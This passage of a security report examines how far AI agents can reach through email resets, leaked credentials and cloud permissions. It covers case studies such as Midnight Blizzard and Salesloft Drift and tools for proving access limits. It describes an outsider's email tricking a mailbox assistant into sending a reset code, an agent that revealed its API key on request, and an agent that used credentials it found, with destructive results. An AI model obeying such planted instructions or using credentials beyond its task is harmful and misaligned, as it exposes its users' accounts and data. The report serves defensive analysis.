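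When she set up the app, the service gave her backup codes, which work in place of the app if she loses her phone. She emailed them to herself for safekeeping. This adds another pair of arrows, one from the mailbox and one from a backup code, and the assistant can read both the mailbox and the codes.

| Arrangement | Accounts within reach |
|---|---|
| Email resets everywhere | 5 |
| Authenticator app on the accounting service | 4 |
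| The same, with backup codes in the mailbox | 5 |

Moving the codes to her file storage wouldn't help, because the assistant could reset the storage password by email and read them there. To protect the accounting service, she has to keep the codes somewhere the assistant can't reach through the mailbox, even indirectly, such as on a sheet of paper in a drawer.

### The Mat Honan case

In August 2012, intruders took over the technology journalist Mat Honan's accounts, one after another, because they wanted his three-character Twitter name. Honan (2012) reconstructed the sequence in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, using Apple's records, the messages he had received and a conversation with one of the intruders.

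His Twitter profile led to his personal website, which showed his Gmail address. Google's recovery page then revealed most of the address to which it would send a reset message, and this belonged to an Apple mailbox. From there the chain ran as follows:

| What the intruders had | What they gained |
|---|---|
| His name, email address and billing address | Amazon account, with the last four digits of his credit card |
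| Billing address and those four digits | Apple account and its mailbox |
| Apple mailbox | Gmail account |
| Gmail account | Twitter account |

The first two steps relied on telephone support. An intruder called Amazon and added a made-up card number to Honan's account, then called again and gave that number as proof of identity. Amazon let him add a new email address, which he used to reset the password. IEEE Spectrum's *Amazon Apple and Google Security Lapses Lead to Takeover of Tech Journalists* explains that the card digits he found were useful only because Honan had given Apple the same card.

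The intruders called Apple at 4:33 p.m. The Gmail password reset message reached the victim's Apple mailbox at 4:52, and by 5:02 they had reset his Twitter password. They also erased his phone, tablet and laptop through his Apple account and deleted his Google account, to stop him from getting back in.

Honan's magazine, *Wired*, repeated the support calls successfully on another account. Apple blamed staff for not fully following its policies, although its support staff had told Honan twice that those few details were enough. Companies can correct weaknesses like these by retraining staff. But in the last two steps, Google and Twitter sent reset messages to the addresses Honan had registered, as they were meant to. He believed two-factor authentication on his Gmail account would have stopped the intruders there.

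### Whether second factors have ended the problem

Second factors are much more widely available than when Honan lost his accounts, and a careful user can use them to protect many accounts from someone who controls the user's mailbox. To test whether email resets are still a serious weakness, Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion*, set up accounts and reset passwords on 50 major websites between August and October 2024, with and without a second factor.

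Of the 50 sites, 33 offered a second factor, but only one required it from the start. Email alone was enough to get into 44 (90%) of the 49 sites that let people log in without a second factor. That is close to the share of sites that allowed resets by email alone in *Email as a Master Key*, although the two samples aren't directly comparable.

Turning on the second factor helped a great deal, since email alone then opened only six of the 33 sites that offered one. It failed at those six because they accepted an emailed code as the second factor and also let people reset the password by email. Wang and colleagues show this with simple logic. Let P stand for knowing the password, E for reading the email and X for getting into the account. The login rule is

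X ⇐ P ∧ E,

which means that P and E together are enough for X. The reset rule is P ⇐ E. Since E gives P, we can replace P with E in the first rule, which leaves X ⇐ E. The user has two factors on paper, but anyone with the mailbox has both.

Backup codes weaken the protection further. Wang and colleagues treat them as equivalent to the authenticator app, because sites accept either. By our count of the access patterns they list, email together with an app code or backup code opens 27 of the 33 sites. A user who keeps every site's backup codes in the mailbox would therefore lose most of that protection.

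Passkeys are cryptographic keys that a phone or computer stores in place of a password. They resist guessing and fake login pages, and 15 of the 49 sites accepted them. But no site relied on passkeys alone, so even after a user adds one, someone who controls their email inbox may still be able to reset the password and log in.

These results describe prominent sites in late 2024, and some of those sites have probably changed since. The researchers also ignored checks for unusual logins, which might stop an intruder on an unfamiliar computer but would be less likely to stop an agent that works in the user's own browser.

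A site's support staff may also allow more than its published login rules do. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) opened accounts on 71 websites, turned on a second factor, and later claimed to have lost the phone and wallet needed to log in. They got back into 37 accounts, and for 26 of these (37% of all accounts tested), access to the registered mailbox was enough. (*The 2FA Illusion* cites this study as showing that email alone recovered 52%, but that figure covers all 37 recoveries.) Six of the 71 sites used email as the second factor, so recovery by email was expected on those sites.

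Some sites asked for details such as the date the account was created or the user's internet provider, but Amft and colleagues note that much of this could also be found in the mailbox. Two business services asked the account's owner to approve the request but sent the question to the same address, so the researchers approved it themselves. Three others waited three to 14 days and sent warnings to the mailbox in the meantime. The delay gives the real owner time to object, unless someone else deletes the warnings first.

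The researchers had set the passwords themselves, so their experiment tested only the second factor. An intruder with access only to the mailbox would also have to reset the password, which most sites allow by email.

Second-factor use is harder to measure. *Email as a Master Key* gives a figure from 2015, at most 6.4% of Google's users, which is too old to describe current habits. Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 12 of whom used text messages as a second factor for at least one account. But people often protect only one or two important accounts, so someone who controls their mailbox can still get into most of their accounts.

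### Agents that read email

The accounts an agent can reach through a mailbox depend on its other tools. An agent that can read email and use a browser can carry out all four steps of a password reset, and it might do so for an innocent reason. If a user asks it to book a flight and the airline rejects the saved password, clicking "forgot password" is an obvious next step, and many people would want their assistant to take it. The PocketOS agent also ran into a credential problem and used what it could find, with far worse results.

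An agent without a browser can't open a password reset link, but it can send a reset code to someone else. Suppose an assistant reads new messages and answers routine ones without approval. An outsider requests a password reset for the user's account at a shop, then emails the user asking for "the latest verification code". If the assistant treats this as an instruction, it will send the code to the outsider. Codes often expire within minutes, but the outsider can send the email right after requesting the reset.

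Reading is the most important mailbox permission, but sending and deleting add to it. An agent that can send email from the user's address can answer questions from support staff, as Amft and colleagues did. An agent that can delete email can remove warnings before the user sees them. Honan's intruders immediately moved Apple's confirmation to the trash, though he says he might have missed it anyway because he rarely checked that mailbox.

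The software between the agent and the mailbox could withhold reset messages and sign-in codes, but these are ordinary emails with no standard wording, so they are hard to recognise reliably. Li, Wang and Sun proposed a solution for mailboxes in general, in which websites add a hidden label to each recovery message and the email provider shows the contents only after the reader gives a second proof of identity. They estimated that such messages make up about 0.4% of all email, so users would rarely notice the extra step. The method would normally stop an agent from reading these messages, because the agent would have no way to give the second proof. But it would protect only the messages that websites label.

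A filter also stops the agent from fetching codes when the user wants it to, so a developer may leave the filter out. A company can check what its own assistant does by requesting a password reset for a test account and asking the assistant to read out the link. A simpler precaution, following Honan's advice, is to use a separate recovery address that has no connection to everyday services, which keeps recovery messages from the agent as long as it can't read that mailbox.

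Once an agent has reset a password, removing its access to the mailbox doesn't reverse the change. The agent, or whoever misled it, may know the new password and may also have changed the account's recovery address. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends account access graphs to cover such changes, in which users or attackers add and remove credentials. After an incident, the owner therefore has to check the mailbox and every account it could open, including each account's recovery address and open sessions.

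## How far have breaches spread from one credential?

In some recent breaches, a single credential led intruders to data at hundreds of organisations, while in others it led to nothing further. Across three well-documented cases, intruders got furthest when they found old access that nobody had removed, or credentials that people had pasted into emails and support requests.

### Midnight Blizzard: from a test account to corporate email

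On 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been stealing its staff's email. The American and British governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group got in by guessing a password, about seven weeks before Microsoft noticed.

In guidance for security teams six days later, Microsoft (2024) described the steps:

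1. The group tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts and got into one in an old test tenant. (A tenant is an organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud.) The account had no second factor.
2. From there, the group took over an old OAuth application, also made for testing, that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It created more OAuth applications of its own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
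4. It used the old test application to give the new applications a role called `full_access_as_app`, which allows access to mailboxes.
5. It signed in to Microsoft's email service through the new applications and copied messages and attachments.

Midnight Blizzard opened only a very small percentage of Microsoft's mailboxes, but they included those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The group seems to have been looking at first for what Microsoft knew about it, so the number of mailboxes it opened probably reflects what it wanted more than what it could reach. Microsoft recommends a different arrangement for applications that need only certain mailboxes, which suggests that the role the group used was not restricted to particular mailboxes.

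Microsoft doesn't name the permission that allowed the fourth step. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, infers that the test application held one of two permissions that let it grant powerful roles. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* assumes that it also created the group's new applications, which would have required a further permission. Both are outside guesses, but something must have allowed the test application to grant the mailbox role.

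The group created new applications during the intrusion, so a closure over a fixed list of Microsoft's applications would have missed them. The take-grant model allows for new items, but its grant rule lets an item pass on only the rights it holds. If the Cloud Security Alliance is right, the test application could grant a role it didn't hold, which that rule doesn't allow.

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached any source code. By March, Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get, or try to get, into other systems, and that it had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained credentials that customers had shared with Microsoft. *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to reset any credentials exposed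 in their correspondence and to check their logs for misuse. Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosted.

A second authentication factor on the test account would probably have stopped the group at the first step, and Microsoft says its current policy would require one. Removing the test application's access to the corporate environment would have been a stronger fix, because it would have confined any intruder to the test tenant, however they got in. Microsoft gives no indication that the application still needed that access.

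### Salesloft Drift: from one supplier to hundreds of customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to their other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens for many companies, and an intruder who took those tokens could use them without breaking into each company separately.

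Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and copied some from environment variables. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took Drift customers' OAuth tokens.

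Salesloft hasn't explained how the intruder got the GitHub tokens or gained access to the AWS environment. The obvious explanation for the AWS access is a secret taken from the code or the environment variables. Salesloft did later replace secrets found in its code, but it doesn't connect them to the AWS access in its summary.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that from 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the main aim was to collect credentials. The intruder also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of mailboxes hosted by Google, but those tokens worked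 only for accounts connected to Drift. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, reconstructed an intrusion into its own Salesforce account (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder logged in late on 12 August, listed the types of record there, and spent part of the next two days studying them. On 17 August, the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job to hide the export. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August.

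Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. On 9 August, the intruder had also tested a customer's Cloudflare token with TruffleHog, the scanner that Demir and colleagues used. That token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from. So there is good evidence that the intruder was looking for further access, but neither Google nor Cloudflare describes an attempt that worked.

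Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations "potentially impacted" by the breach. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* describes more than 700 as targeted, including the identity company Okta, which lost no data. About 40 companies had publicly said they were caught up in the breach. The figure of 700 is therefore better read as the number of organisations the intruder may have reached or tried to reach than as the number that lost data.

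### Why the Drift tokens failed at some companies

The differences between Drift's customers are more informative than the total, because the same intruder used the same kind of token against all of them.

Zscaler, a security company, stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but planned to keep its token active until the end of August. The intruder used that token to take customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Sophos (2025) says that Secureworks removed its Drift instance and every connected integration in April, which presumably left no working token to steal. Sophos still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce.

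Okta had connected Drift to its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token on that account, all of which failed because Okta accepted the token only from a list of approved network addresses. Okta sells identity products, so its report is partly an advertisement, but this control is a Salesforce feature that doesn't depend on those products. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that Salesloft had made Drift's addresses available before the attack.

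Customers whose Salesforce data was stolen could have prevented the theft with an address restriction. Setting one up requires collecting the addresses from each supplier and keeping the list current, and many services don't offer the option. In October 2025, intruders stole tokens in a similar way from Gainsight, another supplier connected to many companies' Salesforce accounts. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and reports that the same controls protected it.

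### The METR key: a breach that didn't spread

On 31 August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of the theft of one of its API keys in March (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personally rented EC2 machine and controlled them through a web page. The page was open to the internet but was supposed to require a Google sign-in. The researcher had relied on an AI tool to write the software, which had a fail-open flaw, meaning it let people in when the login check wasn't working. For several days, anyone who found the page could use it.

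METR suspects that the intruder was searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The intruder told one of the agents to reveal the API key for its model provider, and the agent did. The intruder used that key for three weeks and also added an SSH key, which allows remote login to a machine.

Like Alice in Miller's example, the agent passed on a key that the intruder had no permission to read. Still, training the agent to refuse might not have helped much, because someone who can add an SSH key to a machine can probably find the API key without the agent.

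The intruder used credits worth about $600,000, but METR had received them free from the model developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore describes the sum as the credits' commercial value, not a direct loss. The Russian report *$600.000 улетели в трубу* ("$600,000 down the drain"; Antipov, 2026) does the same in its text, though its headline suggests the money was lost. The headline also claims that the agent decided it was reasonable to hand over the key, but METR doesn't say why the agent complied.

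The breach went no further because the key gave access only to publicly available models. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to those credentials. METR and an outside security firm found no compromise beyond the one key. A login check that refused everyone when it failed would have prevented the theft, and so would keeping METR's key off a personal machine.

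### The three chains compared

| | Midnight Blizzard | Salesloft Drift | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known credential | password of an old test account | Salesloft's GitHub tokens | API key for AI models |
| What it was granted | access to a test tenant | access to Salesloft's repositories | use of public models |
| Further steps | test application; new applications with a mailbox role; email; credentials in the email | Drift's AWS environment; customers' OAuth tokens; Salesforce data | none |
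| Final reach | some corporate email, source code and internal systems | data from many of the 700 or more organisations targeted | about $600,000 of AI credits |
| Time before the company acted | about seven weeks | five months | about three weeks |
| Step whose removal would have stopped it | test application's access to the corporate environment | for each customer, a token that worked from any address | fail-open login |

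The Drift customers come closest to supporting the common claim that one stolen credential is enough to cause a major breach. At Cloudflare, one token gave access to the text of all the support cases. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform behind the thefts. Requiring a second factor on employees' accounts wouldn't have prevented them, because services accept an OAuth token without one. But the token was enough only because it worked from anywhere, as Okta's experience shows. The attack also began before the token was stolen, with steps at Salesloft that may have involved a software flaw nobody has described.

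In the Midnight Blizzard case, Microsoft says there was no vulnerability in its products. The group could enter the test tenant with only a password because the account had no second factor, and could get beyond it because the test application had too much access. At METR, the intruder got in through a software flaw without needing a credential, and the key obtained there gave access to nothing else. At Capital One, the intruder similarly got through a misconfigured firewall before obtaining a credential.

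Faster detection would have helped in some of these breaches more than others. If the METR intruder spent the credits evenly, an alert on the first day would have limited the use to about $30,000. METR missed the theft partly because its own evaluations use so much computing that odd errors and heavy traffic seemed normal. It also had no way to set a spending limit on that key. At Cloudflare, an alert about the first login could have worked, because the intruder waited more than four days before taking the full set of cases. An alert about the final export would have come too late, since the export took three minutes. No realistic alert would have been fast enough to save PocketOS's database.

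In all three breaches, the intruder also created another way in. Midnight Blizzard created applications and a user account, the Drift intruder added a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account, and the METR intruder added an SSH key. Revoking the first credential would have left these in place. So after an incident, a company has to look for access the intruder created, as well as check everything the stolen credential could reach.

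People directed these three intrusions, and the METR agent only answered a request. But *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026), a syndicated article published by KESQ, reports that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing spent days in the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone choosing their targets. The title suggests that working logins played a part, but it doesn't establish which credential opened which system, so the case can't be added to the table.

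### Why known breaches don't give a rate

We can't infer from these cases how often one credential leads to a large breach. Most breaches become public because they spread. A company has to warn its customers or, as happened to Capital One, a stranger finds the stolen data. If an intruder steals a key that opens one unimportant account, the company may never notice, and has little reason to publish a report if it does.

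METR is a partial exception, because it published its incidents as near misses that others could learn from. Most organisations would probably not have published the second one, which occurred in May 2026. A bug in a public tool for querying evaluation results let anyone on the internet who found it access unpublished data, including some sensitive material that METR had put in the database by mistake. Intruders probing METR's systems briefly tried the tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug, and as far as it can tell, no intruder took the data. An independent researcher reported the bug.

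The Drift thefts are less affected by this problem, since the intruder tried tokens from many companies within a few days. But the 40 or so companies that had spoken publicly were less than 6% of those targeted, and they weren't a random sample, because a company that kept the intruder out has a good reason to say so and one that lost a few contact details may prefer to keep quiet.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to take a sample of credentials and trace what each one gives access to. Demir and colleagues took the first step by counting the repositories that each working GitHub token opened. To go further, they would have to log in to other people's systems with any credentials they found in those repositories, which outside researchers can't do without permission. A company can trace access from its own credentials, including the ones in its mailboxes and support requests.

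## What can automated reasoning establish about cloud permissions?

Automated reasoning can prove that a cloud policy refuses every request of a given kind, such as any attempt by an outsider to read customer data. A tool turns the policy into a logical formula and searches for a request that would get through, so the result also covers requests nobody thought to test. But the tool analyzes only the policies, so if the customer data contains a working password, the analysis doesn't show what that password opens.

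### Why effective permissions are hard to read off

A role's effective permissions are what it may do under all the policies that apply to it, taken together. On AWS, a policy is a list of statements. Each one allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes with conditions, such as the network a request must come from. Administrators can attach policies to a user or role, to a resource such as a storage bucket, or to a whole organisation. Organisation-wide policies usually limit what anyone inside may do and grant no permissions themselves.

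Within one account, a request needs at least one statement that allows it, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides that, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. In simplified form, the order is:

1. If any policy explicitly denies the request, refuse it.
2. If the organisation's limits don't allow the request, refuse it.
3. If a policy on the role or the resource allows the request, accept it. Otherwise, refuse it.

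Suppose the cloud role in the nine-item example has a policy that lets it read `customers/*` and start virtual machines. The bucket's own policy denies everyone access to `customers/cards/*`, and the organisation permits only storage operations.

| Request | Decided at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read `customers/orders.csv` | step 3, role's policy allows it | accepted |
| Read `customers/cards/may.csv` | step 1, bucket's policy denies it | refused |
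| Start a virtual machine | step 2, outside the organisation's limit | refused |
| Read `invoices/may.csv` | step 3, no policy allows it | refused |

A reviewer who read only the role's policy would get two of the four answers wrong.

A reviewer who reads every policy can still misunderstand a condition. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message if it comes from one named source, but the second adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition. The prefix makes the condition apply only when a request includes a source, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out.

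Wildcards keep policies short but make it hard to see how much they cover. Microsoft's Azure lets customers put an asterisk almost anywhere in the name of an operation. The pattern `Microsoft.Hardwar*ers/delete` covers deleting both hardware orders and clusters of the devices in which companies keep cryptographic keys. In *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, Parisel (2025) used a program to search for the most far-reaching pattern matching each of the 15,481 operations in Azure's catalogue, excluding obvious patterns such as a lone asterisk. For about half of the operations, the program found a pattern that covered operations in more than one Azure service.

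The program generated these patterns, so the result shows how easily an administrator could write one but doesn't measure how many companies have done so. A harmless pattern can also become broader if Microsoft adds an operation whose name matches it.

### How Zelkova compares two policies

Zelkova, the tool that Backes and colleagues built at Amazon, has one basic check, which is whether one policy allows any request that another refuses. In their example about a university course's files, Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y has one statement that lets everybody read everything in the folder `cs240/` and another that denies students the answers.

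Let p stand for the principal who makes a request, a for the action and r for the resource. The two statements of policy Y become

Y₀: a = getObject ∧ r matches "cs240/*"

Y₁: a = getObject ∧ p = students ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"

where ∧ means "and" and getObject is the action of reading a file. The policy accepts a request if the first statement fits and the second doesn't, so Y = Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁. A longer policy works the same way: at least one "allow" must fit, and no "deny" may.

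Zelkova then passes the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values of p, a and r that make the formula true. To find out whether X allows any request that Y denies, the solver looks for values that satisfy X ∧ ¬Y. There are none, because X allows only three requests (students reading the exam, and assistants reading the exam or the answers) and Y allows all three.

The opposite comparison, Y ∧ ¬X, does have solutions, such as a stranger reading `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`. Policy Y's only denial stops students from reading one file, so anyone can read the rest of the folder.

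Customers can state a requirement as a policy too. If the university wants people to read course files only from its own network, an administrator writes a policy that allows reading them only from that network and allows all actions other than reading. Any real policy that allows something this one denies breaks the requirement.

Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves them quickly in all cases. For example, a solver looking for a name that matches several patterns at once may have to track its position in each pattern. Ten patterns with ten positions each give ten billion combinations. Storing one combination takes little memory, but the solver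 may have to go through a great many.

The problem is still decidable, unlike the general question that Harrison and colleagues studied, and most real policies are easy to analyze. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solvers time out or a policy contains something it can't handle, and a cautious analyst should treat that result as a "maybe".

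Small changes in a pattern can make an easy question very hard for a solver. For example, every text that matches `ab*b*b*b` also matches `a*b*b*b`, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can match the extra "b". The two general-purpose solvers that Zelkova used both failed to prove this, so Amazon added its own solver for such patterns.

### From a formula to a list of who has access

A yes-or-no answer is useful only to people who know what to ask, so Amazon developed stratified abstraction, a method that turns a policy into a short list of statements about who has access.

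Suppose a policy allows requests from network A or network B, and also any request from organisation 2. But it denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The method starts with the broadest description, "any network, any organisation", and asks Zelkova whether the policy allows some request that no narrower description covers. It doesn't, so the method tries four narrower descriptions, one for each network and organisation that the policy names. It keeps "network A" and "organisation 2", because each allows requests that no further detail would capture. The other two fail the test, so it combines them and asks about "network B and organisation 1", which the policy allows. After six questions, the list is complete:

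- requests from network A
- requests from organisation 2
- requests from network B that come from organisation 1.

Every request that the policy allows fits at least one line. The list may overstate access, which is safer for a security review than understating it. For example, a request from organisation 2 over network B fits the second line, but the policy denies it.

AWS offers this analysis to customers through IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the service applies Zelkova repeatedly with increasingly specific questions. Its external findings report access by anyone outside a "zone of trust", an account or organisation that the customer chooses. The role of a company's own agent is normally inside that zone, so external findings do not cover its access.

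In June 2025, AWS added internal findings, which list the users and roles inside an organisation that can access chosen resources. The service produces them by combining policies on identities, resources and the whole organisation. AWS lists six types of resource that internal findings cover: two types of storage bucket, DynamoDB database tables and streams, and two types of snapshot from its relational databases. Stored secrets and roles aren't on the list. A company can therefore learn that its agent's role can read a bucket, but the findings won't show who can read a password in AWS's own vault or take on a more powerful role.

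The findings also lag behind changes. AWS may need 30 minutes to update an external finding after somebody edits a policy, and up to 24 hours after a change to some organisation-wide policies. It checks internal access once a day. An agent that runs all night could use new access well before anyone sees a finding about it.

AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes another type of finding, which lists permissions that a role hasn't used within a chosen period. Such a finding might have drawn attention to the Capital One firewall's role, which had permission to list the bank's buckets but didn't ordinarily do so.

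### Combining several policies

Zelkova was built for single policies, and simply combining its answers can give the wrong result. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read a bucket called Photo in account 222.

| Photo bucket's policy | Ace's own policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| allows account 111 | none | refused |
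| none | allows reading Photo | refused |
| allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | accepted |

If an analyst asks Zelkova whether the bucket's policy allows Ace, the answer is no even in the last row, because that policy names only the account. But AWS accepts the request, since account 111 has access and passes it on to Ace through Ace's own policy. Barnett and colleagues' model therefore checks the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for its account. If no policy denies the request, AWS accepts it when

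own ∧ (named ∨ delegated),

where "own" means that Ace's policy allows the request, "named" that the bucket's policy allows Ace directly, and "delegated" that it allows Ace's account. The symbol ∨ means "or". The full model extends this approach to the other types of policy and principal, and turns the whole combination into one formula for the solver.

Barnett and colleagues tested their model against the program that decides real requests, but they did not prove that the two match. Their roughly 1,500 test cases covered the possible combinations of policy types and of policies that allow a request, deny it or don't mention it. The model and the program gave the same result in every case. The tests also revealed two cases that AWS's public documentation did not describe correctly, and AWS has since changed the text.

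The tests focused on how policies combine and relied on Zelkova to interpret each policy, so they would be unlikely to catch a mistake in how Zelkova interprets a complicated condition. The extra work takes little time. Across a million requests, the median answer took 182 milliseconds, and 99% arrived within 349 milliseconds.

### Reading data and obtaining a role that can read it

An agent's role may lack permission to read customer data but be able to take on a second role that has it. A check of whether the first role may read the data correctly returns no, even though the agent can get the data in two steps. Policies allow or deny taking on a role as they do other actions, so a solver can check each step, but a separate search has to join the steps into a chain.

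*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three roles. The first can take on the second, the second can take on the third, and the third can attach new policies to the first. A program that starts with the first role can therefore rewrite its own permissions and make itself an administrator. The tool Xu and colleagues built for Amazon's security reviews uses Zelkova to determine which connections exist in the permissions graph, then a different program to search the graph for dangerous patterns.

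Amazon's development teams marked 7% of this tool's findings as not useful, mostly because another safeguard already dealt with the problem. Only 0.1% of all findings were plain errors. These figures don't show how many dangerous chains the tool missed.

Missed chains are the main subject of Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, a study of privilege escalation, in which someone uses the permissions they have to gain others. The researchers went through more than 14,000 AWS operations and grouped the ways in which permissions can pass from one item to another into 219 templates:

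| How a principal gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Request | attach a policy to itself | 15 |
| Delegation | have a service give another item a new role | 149 |
| Inheritance | join a group | 6 |
| Code execution | change the code of a function that runs under another role | 42 |
| Credential takeover | create a new access key for another user | 7 |

The code execution route matters most for coding agents. An agent that can edit a function's code can use that function's role, even if no policy lets the agent take on the role directly.

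TAC, the resulting tool, spreads permissions through a graph until nothing new appears, much like the closure procedure. A revised version of the study from 2026 compares it with three older tools. PMapper follows chains of users and roles, while Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for fixed lists of known patterns. The table gives the share of escalations that each tool missed:

| Test set | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
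|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 configurations written by a language model | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 public exercises | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real configurations | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older tools' failures are more informative than TAC's perfect score. The same team wrote the templates and built the largest test set, and the language model worked from published attack techniques and the 31 public exercises. An undocumented escalation route might therefore be missing from both the tool and the test. Two real configurations are also too few to estimate a rate, though both contained chains of at least five steps, which pattern-matching tools are poorly suited to finding.

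TAC's graph records only whether a principal holds a permission, so someone must first work out which permissions remain after denials and conditions are applied. A solver can do this, and Xu and colleagues use Zelkova for it. On the largest real configuration, with 251 users, roles and services, TAC finished within 40 seconds.

Companies don't always want to show an outside auditor their whole configuration, so TAC has a second mode in which the customer gets one question at a time about who holds which permission and may decline to answer. On the 500 artificial configurations, this mode missed 57% of escalations with a limit of ten questions and 27% with a limit of a hundred.

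An incomplete view can also hide chains from someone who holds only a few credentials. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) point out in *SkyEye* that existing tools usually examine each credential separately, although a credential often lacks permission to list its own policies. SkyEye combines the information available through several credentials. An agent's report that it can't find out what its role allows is therefore no evidence that the role allows little.

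### Whether customers need formal guarantees

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) described building a simplified version of Zelkova. Kaushik, then an undergraduate researcher and an intern at a cloud security start-up, argued that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space" but still encouraged companies to try such tools. Kaushik also said that a proof is only as good as the requirement it checks, and that comparing two policies is an awkward way to express broad requirements.

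The people at Amazon who make and use these tools see more value in them. Backes and colleagues object that simple pattern checks don't account for what a policy means. Their queue example supports this, because a check that looks only for open access without a condition would pass both policies, including the one that lets anybody write to the queue.

An Amazon security team had been combining Zelkova's answers with its own shortcuts before it switched to the model of Barnett and colleagues. The two methods agreed on all 3,819 requests, and the new one took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team accepted the delay because the new model had passed systematic tests and covered more types of policy. The agreement partly supports Kaushik, since the team's less formal method of combining policies was good enough for those requests. But both methods relied on Zelkova for the individual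 policies, so the comparison doesn't show that customers could do without a solver.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to count how often simple checks and a solver disagree on real policies, and how many of those disagreements matter. Price and speed are weak reasons to avoid solvers on AWS, where answers take a fraction of a second and external findings are free, although AWS charges for internal and unused-access findings. Kaushik's point about requirements is harder to answer, because even though stratified abstraction removes the need to write a requirement in advance, a person still has to read the resulting list and decide whether each line is acceptable.

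### What the policies leave out

For an agent, many of the important steps don't appear in any cloud policy. In the nine-item example, an analysis of the company's AWS policies would find only part of the route:

| Step | Would the policies show it? |
|---|---|
| repository to deploy token | no, the token is text in a file |
| deploy token to pipeline | no, if another company hosts the pipeline |
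| pipeline to cloud role | yes, if the pipeline runs on AWS |
| cloud role to customer data | yes |
| cloud role to mailbox | only if AWS policies control the mailbox |
| mailbox to supplier account | no, the supplier's website sets the reset rules |

An analysis that began with the agent's own permissions would stop at the repository. It could prove that no AWS policy gives the agent access to customer data, even though the agent could still reach the data with the token. Accounts at other providers cause the same problem. The PocketOS agent found a token for Railway, which an analysis of another provider's policies would not have covered.

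Policies don't record how programs behave either, so the analysis would miss the kind of change Karp described, in which a service starts to act differently while all permissions stay the same.

Policies may not identify the agent. If it shares a cloud machine with other programs, the analysis can only describe the role they all use. That role doesn't show which permissions the agent's own task requires.

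An analyst can add some of the missing steps to the access graph by hand, for example by writing a rule for each working key that a scanner finds. A solver's proof is especially useful when it shows that access is impossible. If the agent's role can't read anything in a bucket, the agent can't use that role to collect any key stored there, including keys that the scanner failed to recognise.

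## What have measurements of agent systems' authority found?

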